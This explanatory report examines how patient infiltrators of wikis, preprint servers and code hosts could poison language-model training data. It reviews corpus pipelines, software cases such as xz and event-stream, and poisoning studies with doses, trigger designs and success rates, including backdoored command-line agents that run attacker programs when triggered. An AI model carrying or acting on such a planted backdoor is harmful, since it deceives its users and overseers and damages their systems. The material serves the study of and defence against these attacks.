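# Patient infiltration of the wikis, preprint servers and code hosts that feed AI training data

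## How does openly contributed text become training data?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text and code, its training corpus, and can then write text and code. Developers take most of the corpus from the public web. Part of it comes from sites where volunteers write and check the material: Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit; arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them; and GitHub, a host for software projects, many of them open to outside contributors. The communities behind these sites decide who may contribute and what stays up, and model developers copy the material that remains.

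The copying can be abused. Someone could do useful work on such a site for months or years, earn the trust of the people who run it, and then use that trust to place material that changes a model. How well this would work depends on what happens to a contribution after it goes online and how much weight it has in training.

### Training, and tampering with it

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. After enough cookery text, it will continue "bring the water to the" with "boil". Many developers add a short stage near the end of pretraining, known as midtraining or annealing, that uses a smaller and more selective mixture of data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5.9 trillion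 tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining. A model at this point can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question about soup with more questions about soup. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, in the form of worked examples and feedback, to turn the model into an assistant or agent that responds to a request for a soup recipe with the recipe.

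Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change can be general. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained small models on text that favoured one brand over a rival (Citroën over Renault, in one case) and found that the models' preferences shifted the same way. A backdoor is a narrower change, a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular word, phrase or other pattern, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer gardening questions normally but switch to rhyme whenever a question contains the trigger "foxgloves". A tester who never asked about foxgloves would miss the backdoor.

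### From a contribution to a corpus

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, is a convenient example because its makers published both the data and the recipe. Developers of the leading commercial models disclose much less.

When a volunteer adds a paragraph to a Wikipedia article, other editors may correct or delete it. The version that is live when someone copies the whole site goes into a snapshot, which corpus builders sometimes reuse for years. The Olmo team took Wikipedia from an earlier corpus with a cut-off of March 2023, so a model family described in December 2025 was trained on encyclopedia text more than two and a half years old. The team used a program called WikiExtractor to strip out the formatting codes, and discarded documents of 25 words or fewer to remove template pages and parsing failures. *Olmo 3* describes no quality classifier for this source, so the team in effect relied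 on the filtering that Wikipedia's editors had already done.

Other companies can work from fresher copies. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners of the paid data service for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) reports that the service offers snapshots, on-demand pulls and streaming updates. A partner may use these feeds for training, looking up facts while answering a user, or both. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats every outside source of this kind as a supplier whose content can change without notice. The change then enters the dataset unnoticed unless the developer records the state of the source when copying it.

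The river paragraph can also reach the training data through the open web, since other sites copy Wikipedia, but text from this route goes through much heavier filtering. The Olmo team started with 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Rules against spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and non-English text cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, and then long strings of text that recurred across the collection, left 9.7 billion. One classifier sorted each page into one of 24 topics, and another gave it a quality score. The team then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times.

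A preprint can enter Olmo's training data in two ways. The Olmo team included arXiv papers from an older collection with a cut-off of April 2023, chiefly because it preserves the original LaTeX, the typesetting code in which authors write formulas. The same paper can also enter as a PDF. The institute's crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories, gathered 238 million PDFs up to December 2024, and software converted the pages to plain text. The team then removed non-English files, near-duplicates, documents that exposed personal data and documents made up largely of tables or numbers, which left 108 million. None of these steps checked whether a paper's claims were true.

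A code file's path into training data begins in a public GitHub repository. Dolma 3 takes its code from Stack-Edu, a subset of a larger GitHub collection filtered for educational value. The previous generation, OLMo 2, used code from permissively licensed repositories with at least two stars (GitHub users' bookmarks or marks of approval), according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). A minimum star count excludes projects nobody has noticed, but it provides little information about who wrote the remaining code. One file can also become many training documents. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus whose developers removed duplicate files, then supplemented the raw code with summaries, tests, commit messages and translations into other programming languages.

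The last step before training is mixing, which means deciding how many tokens to take from each source. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and scored them on a set of test tasks. They fitted a statistical model to predict the scores from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted result, while limiting the repetition of any one source to about four to seven times. A passage in the final mix may still not be used in training. *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on a suite of language models trained on the same mix, shows that a run of 2 trillion tokens covers only about 30 percent of the mix's Wikipedia text.

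### How much comes from wikis, papers and code

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. The table shows the composition of Dolma 3, with percentages and ratios calculated from the counts in *Olmo 3*. The pool is all the data left after cleaning, and the mix is what the team drew from it for pretraining.

| Source | Share of documents in the pool | Share of documents in the mix | Share of tokens in the mix | Tokens in the mix per token in the pool |
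|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97% | 81% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| GitHub code | 1.7% | 13.6% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers in LaTeX | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3's pool and Common Crawl at 97 percent. In the mix that the models trained on, Wikipedia (together with Wikibooks, its sister project for textbooks) accounts for a larger share of documents and a smaller share of tokens, because its entries average about 600 tokens, against some 5,600 for an arXiv paper. The last column shows where the team gave extra weight. Code appears about three times over and arXiv papers more than twice. Wikipedia got no extra weight, and the team left out roughly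 a third of it.

Other developers have treated Wikipedia differently. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, reports sampling weights of 8 for Wikipedia, academic papers and most code in the first phase of pretraining. English web pages got 4, 1 or 0, depending on a score for educational value. Relative to the amount available, the model therefore saw Wikipedia text eight times as often as text from web pages with middling scores. The project chose these weights after comparing 13 mixtures, mainly on Japanese-language tests. Yet Wikipedia is so much smaller than the web that multiplying out the weights gives its four language editions only about 0.4 percent of the first-phase mixture.

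Soofi S, a model for German and English, shows the same pattern. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model trained on English Wikipedia five times in the main phase, where it made up 0.2 percent of the tokens, and twice more in the annealing phase, where it made up 0.3 percent. For comparison, the paper lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, whose wiki share rose from 0.6 to 1.3 percent between the same two phases. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an openly licensed corpus whose developers assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and set them to repeat six times over a trillion tokens.

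The stage of training at which a source is used also matters. The Olmo team argues that small but valuable sources may have little effect in pretraining and do more good in midtraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a similar plan for an earlier Nvidia model, with a first phase that favoured variety and two later phases that relied mainly on high-quality datasets such as Wikipedia. In Olmo 3's midtraining, about 3 billion tokens, or 3 percent of that stage, are synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia. That is more text than Wikipedia itself supplied in pretraining, and a search of the midtraining data for Wikipedia articles would not find these questions and answers.

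Wikipedia may also influence which other pages are selected for training data. Graf and colleagues describe quality classifiers as typically trained on signals such as similarity to Wikipedia or educational value. Dolma 3's own classifier does not fit this description, since its examples of good text were instructions, chat transcripts and popular explanations from Reddit. The widely used DCLM filter had similar examples and also left Wikipedia out, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains. But classifiers can favor encyclopedic style even when nobody intended it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) compared web pages with versions rewritten in the style of Wikipedia articles, and three classifiers meant to detect educational value gave the rewritten versions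 higher average scores.

Token share is therefore a poor guide to influence, and it probably understates Wikipedia's. None of these figures measures how much effect a single passage could have.

### Four routes into a corpus

The most familiar route is brief vandalism, in which someone with no standing on a site makes a false or malicious edit and moves on. The edit reaches a training corpus only if a snapshot or crawl captures it before another editor reverts it.

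Strangers with no standing on a site can compensate by posting in bulk. Graf and colleagues studied automated comments on ordinary websites, where nobody has to trust the person posting. They estimated that a planted passage has about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the final training corpus, a figure they call the inclusion probability. They judged the route practical because earlier experiments had produced backdoors with as few as 250 documents.

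An attacker can instead take over an account, or some other means of publishing, that the community already trusts. The attacker then has full rights immediately, but loses them when the real owner notices. In a close parallel from software, Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026 attackers used a compromised component in the automated release system of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting programs to language models, to publish a version that stole users' credentials. The attackers did not need to win over the project's developers.

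Contributor infiltration means earning trust in an open project through useful work while secretly planning to abuse that trust later. The standard example is xz, a widely used compression tool, where one account contributed for more than two years before a backdoor into users' computers appeared in the 2024 releases.

Infiltrators differ from other attackers in that they have earned the project's trust. They use their own accounts, their record of good work is real, and the project granted any special rights by its normal procedure. Reverting newcomers' bad edits, limiting bulk posting and securing logins are sensible defences, but they have little to detect when an infiltrator has a long record and a valid password. Infiltration also takes a lot of work. Spending two years fixing other people's mistakes only makes sense if it gets the attacker something that a script posting comments could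 not, such as a passage that draws less scrutiny and stays up longer, in a source that developers filter lightly and sometimes repeat in training.

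## What did patient intruders do in software projects?

The best-documented cases of contributor infiltration are in software, because open-source projects discuss their work on public mailing lists and keep a dated record of every change to the code. When the xz backdoor was discovered in 2024, investigators could read more than two years of the intruder's messages and contributions.

### The xz backdoor

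xz Utils contains a compression tool and a library, liblzma, that other programs use to compress and decompress data. Lasse Collin designed the xz file format in the 2000s with help from others, and it became common on Linux systems. By 2021 Collin was the project's sole, unpaid maintainer, the person with authority to accept changes and publish releases. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructed how a contributor using the name Jia Tan came to share that authority.

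| Date | Event | Time since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first patch (a proposed change) | – |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges a first change from Jia Tan | 3 months |
| April to June 2022 | Unknown accounts press Collin to move faster or step aside | 6 to 8 months |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly to the code | 14 months |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release | 17 months |
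| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor | 28 months |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund discloses the backdoor publicly | 29 months |

The first patch added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox considers them harmless even in hindsight. By late April 2022, Collin had accepted four of the patches.

Then someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that patches took years to go in, and someone signing as Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delays and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping privately and might take a bigger role. Kumar answered that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what they could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand part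 of the project to someone else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person runs under false identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that some of the accounts had encryption keys created on the day of the user's first message or a few days before, though a user can make a new key for an old account. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on the security company Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist, points to similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. None of this is proof, and a system administrator at the Electronic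 Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that coincidence remained possible.

Jia Tan's authority grew in small steps. In October 2022 Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, and in November Collin set up a shared address for bug reports. The changes of 30 December are the first firm evidence that Jia Tan had commit access, the right to alter the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan became the contact for bugs that Google's automated testing service found in xz, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a host that Jia Tan controlled.

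In ordinary software, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer. Jia Tan put most of the xz backdoor inside files that looked like sample data for testing the compressor. The project had included such files for years, some of them deliberately corrupt, so nobody had much reason to examine new ones. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the step that built the hidden code into xz's library, liblzma, was missing from the public repository and appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify the remote-login program SSH in a way that makes it load liblzma. On those systems the attacker could have run commands without logging in.

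The code still had to reach users. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to urge an update, and in late March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to take the new version, with other unknown accounts writing in support. On 29 February, an outside developer had proposed a routine clean-up that would have cut the link between SSH and liblzma. The project that maintained the link accepted the change on 5 March. The change could have undone 28 months of preparation by making the backdoor useless before it spread. Cox reports speculation that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried.

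Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by investigating odd behaviour on a development version of Debian. Remote logins were using too much processor time, and a tool for detecting memory errors was reporting faults. A login attempt that failed in 0.3 seconds with the old library took 0.8 seconds with the new one. Freund, who says they are not a security researcher, first suspected Debian's packaging, then traced the problem to xz itself. The public warning came 35 days after Jia Tan added the backdoor, when the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

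Others had already seen the memory errors, which appeared on Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a purported fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then a new release containing an altered backdoor. Because maintainers handle bug reports as well as code, Jia Tan was the person best placed to explain away the errors the backdoor had caused.

### Who was Jia Tan?

About two weeks after the disclosure, Fortune (2024) reported that the culprit was still unknown and that a state had probably sponsored the operation. In Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier also inferred that a nation-state was responsible, because the code and the route into the project were sophisticated. Other groups may also have the skill and patience this took. The administrator who spoke to The Intercept saw no indication yet of whether a state, a hacking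 group or a lone developer was responsible.

Securelist considered three explanations. A small team might have run a three-year operation, one person might have run it using several identities, or Jia Tan might have been a real contributor who earned the maintainer role honestly and was then manipulated by a team early in 2024. The Jia Tan account added the malicious code at hours that did not match its earlier working pattern, which fits a change of operator, but also a rushed job or a team dividing up the work.

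Some evidence suggests that the xz backdoor was being prepared before 2024. In June 2023 Hans Jansen submitted a performance improvement that the backdoor later relied on, and the same name reappeared in March 2024 to promote the infected release. Jia Tan's first known contribution to any open project, made to another compression library in 2021, replaced a function with a less secure one. That could have been carelessness, but together with Jansen's return it makes a plot confined to early 2024 hard to believe. If an honest maintainer did give in to outsiders in 2024, xz is a poor example of contributor infiltration.

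### event-stream took weeks

An earlier intruder needed far less time. JavaScript developers download packages, which are reusable pieces of code, from a registry called npm. In 2018 one of these packages, event-stream, had about two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages and no longer used this one. iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer* reports that a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed Tarr to ask about taking it over, and that Tarr agreed.

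Tarr's *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) explains why Tarr shared publishing rights to the package with someone who offered to help. Tarr had written event-stream for fun, and maintaining a popular package brought responsibility without pay. Sharing rights in this way was normal among npm developers, and to Tarr this looked like someone "actually trying to help me".

Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, place the approach between 5 August and 4 September 2018. In their account, right9ctrl received full publishing rights before making a handful of harmless changes, such as better examples and an updated readme file. On 9 September right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream. The addition looked welcome, since a user had asked for the same feature in 2015 and Tarr had approved of the idea.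 On 5 October, one to two months after the first approach, a new version of flatmap-stream came out with malicious code in it, and projects that accepted updates automatically began to receive it.

According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code worked only when developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, built a release of their app. The altered app then looked for customers holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their keys. Everyone else who installed the package saw nothing unusual. A trigger hides a language model's backdoor in the same way, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

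As with xz, the public source code looked clean. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in an industry catalogue of attacks, explains that the malicious lines were only in the copy uploaded to npm, which did not require uploads to match the public repository. Developers also found the attack by luck. The code used an outdated function, and on 29 October a developer asked why an unrelated tool was printing a warning about it. Another user suspected an attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. By then the malicious code had reached several releases of Copay.

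### What reviewers caught at the Linux kernel

Nobody found the malicious code in xz or event-stream by reviewing it before release. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would accept deliberately flawed changes, without asking the reviewers first. In August 2020 they sent patches under two false names to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They described the results in a paper on "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code), which they withdrew in April 2021 after a public dispute.

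*Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021), an investigation for the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, found five patches submitted under the false names. The Minnesota researchers said one was a genuine fix, sent from a computer they had already set up with the fake identity. Kernel developers rejected three of the other four, first replying between four and a half hours and six days after submission. They accepted the fourth. Its author had meant it to be faulty but misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, so the patch was correct. The University of Minnesota accepted this account and apologised in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

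Mason and colleagues concluded that the review process had worked as intended. However, three bad patches are a small sample, and they came from accounts with no history in the project. The experiment therefore tested how reviewers treat strangers, while a patient infiltrator spends months becoming known to them.

The aftermath of the 2020 experiment provides better evidence about trusted contributors. The same research group had sent roughly 400 bug fixes since 2018 under real names. In April 2021 it sent several more, which were so poor that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, suspected a second experiment and asked the community to stop accepting anything from the university. Developers then rechecked 435 earlier commits. They found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 25 had been faulty but were already fixed or removed. About one commit in seven had passed its original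 review with a fault. According to the university, every patch before the 2020 experiment was an honest attempt to fix a bug. A deliberate fault that looked like an honest one would have gone through the same review, and reviewers could not have learned the motive from the code alone.

The suspicion alone created a lot of work. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board thanked 85 developers for helping with the recheck. Some of the suspicion was also misplaced. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, although Kroah-Hartman was still saying on 29 April that its commits were made in "bad faith". Machek asked whether the kernel developers owed an apology too.

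### The takeover attempts of 2024

Seventeen days after the xz disclosure, the heads of two foundations that support open software published a warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). It described a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names but from overlapping addresses. The sender or senders urged the foundation to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, without naming any, and wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported it to those projects and to the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

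Ginn and Arasaratnam listed warning signs for maintainers, including persistent requests for authority from people the community barely knows, endorsements from other little-known accounts, files that nobody can read, and pressure to rush a review. They also advised maintainers to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate or guilty, because such attacks exploit their sense of duty. Among other measures, they recommended having a second developer review even a maintainer's changes. They conceded that such general security practices would not stop a persistent attempt.

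The alert is good evidence that people tried to gain control of these projects, but weaker evidence of infiltration. It does not show what they would have done with the access. Unlike Jia Tan, they did no useful work for the projects first, which made them easier to refuse.

### Shai-Hulud used stolen trust

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself), became public on 15 September 2025, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) records that it had compromised more than 500 npm packages by 23 September. These included packages from CrowdStrike, a large security company.

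The worm searched each computer it reached for passwords and access keys. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), it then logged in to npm as the developer whose keys it had found and spread through that developer's packages. Anyone who installed one of these packages could become the next victim. As with LiteLLM, the attackers relied on trust that legitimate developers had earned.

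Later worms have worked the same way. In August 2026 attackers used compromised GitHub accounts to spread ChainDrop, a variant of Shai-Hulud. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported over 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 on the same day. In September an already documented version of Shai-Hulud appeared in four npm releases after a gap of 111 days, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). By October the technology blogger Rod Trent was calling such attacks ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026).

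Jia Tan spent 28 months getting a backdoor into one project, though a great many systems depended on it. Shai-Hulud reached 500 packages about a week after its discovery. An attacker who mainly wants to reach many projects quickly has little reason to choose Jia Tan's slow method.

### The stages of infiltration

Most of these attempts followed parts of the same sequence. The intruder chooses an overstretched project, does useful work, applies social pressure, obtains rights and abuses them, and then someone discovers the abuse. Only xz clearly went through all six stages.

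The choice of project made the intruder's task much easier. Collin was short of time and Tarr had lost interest, so an offer of help solved a real problem for both. Each could also decide alone to hand over control. At OpenJS, a council with a security policy considered the request and turned it down.

Useful work and social pressure seem to be partial substitutes. Tarr wanted to be rid of event-stream, so right9ctrl needed almost no record of contributions and no one else to apply pressure. The people who wrote to OpenJS relied on pressure alone and failed. Jia Tan used both. The complaints made the project's need for help look urgent, and the patches made Jia Tan the obvious person to provide it. Such patches once took a skilled person many hours to write, but AI agents can now write many of them.

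Rights in one project can also help someone gain standing in another. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the disclosure, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign of bad intent by Collin, who was updating contact details, but the proposal vouched for Jia Tan to a much larger community.

When the two successful intruders abused their access, both hid code in a file that resembled test data and published a package that differed from the public source. Reproducible builds can expose such a mismatch by letting people compare the two versions. Both intrusions were discovered later and by accident, because the planted code disturbed programs that people were running. In xz it slowed logins, and in event-stream it set off a warning about outdated functions. Planted text, such as a false sentence in an encyclopedia, would probably not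 produce this kind of clue.

### How many cases are there?

Of these cases, only xz appears to meet a strict definition of patient infiltration, in which an intruder earns trust over a long period and then abuses it. The event-stream intruder abused trust but made little effort to earn it. The Minnesota researchers ran a test with new identities, and the people who approached OpenJS never got in. Cox described xz as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software.

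The true number may be higher. Luck exposed the xz backdoor, so Schneier argued that similar operations have probably succeeded before. His reasoning is sound, since some backdoors will escape notice if discovery depends on an engineer investigating a half-second delay. But one lucky discovery can't show how many others there are. Securelist also expected more incidents like xz to emerge within months, but the large npm attacks of 2025 and 2026 described above used stolen credentials.

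The known cases may give a distorted picture of how infiltrators behave. People found the xz and event-stream intrusions because the code caused visible problems, so a more careful intruder would be missing from the sample. The xz case is also famous partly because it took so long. Quick takeovers of neglected packages, like event-stream, might be more common and attract less attention.

Hindsight can also exaggerate the planning, because once people knew what Jia Tan had done, every earlier action looked like preparation. Cox notes that a 2023 change to the project's automated testing, which made later abuse easier, may have been innocent. Collin had to judge such changes at the time, from a contributor whose work had been good for more than a year.

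## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

One altered release was enough to put the xz backdoor on every computer that installed it. A training corpus is harder to corrupt, because one planted passage among billions or trillions of tokens will usually have no noticeable effect. Whether a single trusted contributor could plant enough text depends largely on how much the attacker's intended effect requires.

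Researchers estimate how much text is needed by planting it in the training data of models they build themselves. So far, the amount depends mainly on the attacker's aim. A few hundred documents have made models produce nonsense when they encounter a trigger, but getting models to reliably take a harmful action when triggered took about half a million documents. Small amounts of text also shifted models' general preferences, but post-training then removed most of the shift.

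### Share of the corpus or number of documents?

Early experiments measured the dose as a poison rate, the share of the corpus that is planted. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 100 billion tokens each. They tested four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, and three still had a measurable effect after post-training. Two of these aimed to make models respond to a trigger, one by producing gibberish and the other by repeating a private prompt, while the third aimed to make them favour one product or false fact over its rival. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training, although the trigger still made the answers strange.

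Zhang and colleagues then lowered the rate for the gibberish attack alone. The attack clearly persisted at 0.001 percent, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001 percent.

The larger the training corpus, the more text an attacker must plant to make up a fixed share of it. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so 0.1 percent would be 5.9 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues thought 0.1 percent was within an attacker's reach, partly because Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data for an earlier OLMo model. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up about 0.04 percent of tokens, so even an attacker who rewrote every article would not reach 0.1 percent. If the success of an attack depends on the share of planted text, the largest models should be the hardest to poison.

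### Nonsense on a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by holding the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget well, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random points in training, and they trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

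The planted documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely options. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold for this behaviour is somewhere between 100 and 250.

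The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was no weaker in the larger model, even though the planted share was more than 20 times smaller. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of planted documents. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

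A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German on a trigger. To avoid the cost of full training runs, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the number of planted samples again predicted success far better than the rate did. But the attack needed more planted samples in total when there were many in each batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text, but they did not test this directly.

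The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80 percent of the time. The number of poisoned examples needed was similar for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

The largest test of a planted trigger among these experiments comes from France. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of English-French models in which the developers planted two harmless language-switching backdoors for other researchers to study. The models had 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which is much closer to commercial practice. Each backdoor had 25,600 planted samples, each used once in training. On 1,000 test documents, the largest model switched to French 99.3 percent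 of the time and to German 99.0 percent. The smallest switched about 90 percent of the time for each language.

This shows that a backdoor can survive dilution in trillions of tokens. It does not confirm the figure of 250, because the developers used about a hundred times as many samples and did not try fewer.

Backdoors can also fade with further training on clean text. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline varied with how the planted samples had been arranged in the training batches, but the team compared only three arrangements and so drew no conclusion about why.

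Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. With 2,000 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This is only limited reassurance, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose examples that oppose it so exactly. Souly and colleagues say they did not establish whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' models did survive it, with about a million tokens of planted text.

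### Harmful action on a trigger

An agent that runs commands on a user's computer can do more damage than a model that only produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in pretraining data could make such an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was planted. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent, using worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally practice on tasks with checkable results.

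The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a certain kind of file path, an ordinary string that can appear in the user's own request. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

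With the ordinary-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which varied widely, from 24.4 to 83.5 percent for the middle model. The rate for a single try is lower, at 50.9 percent for the largest model. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a deployed agent would meet a trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success.

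The rare-string trigger was much weaker. With the largest model, it worked at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5 percent of prompts. Its success rate on a single try was 1.8 percent, which would have produced at least one success on roughly 40 percent of prompts if all had been equally vulnerable. The backdoor therefore worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest.

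Clean post-training did not remove the behaviour. For the ordinary-string trigger, the largest model's average rose from 30.2 percent after pretraining to 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training, probably because the model had learned how an agent issues commands. The later stages hardly changed it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have underestimated the problem.

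Ordinary testing would not have found it either. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks. Without the trigger, they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, compared with none for clean models.

The amount of planted text was far larger than in the gibberish experiments. Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 percent of the 100-billion-token corpus, so 0.1 percent is about 500,000 documents of the same average length. They also trained models on smaller amounts of planted text, but only once per combination. The table shows the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries, after all post-training. The last column gives averages over three runs, and a dash marks an unreported combination. The smaller models' runs with small amounts of planted text used smaller corpora.

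| Model and trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary string | 0.0% | – | – | 92.7% |
| 1.7B, ordinary string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 51.9% |
| 0.6B, ordinary string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 13.1% |
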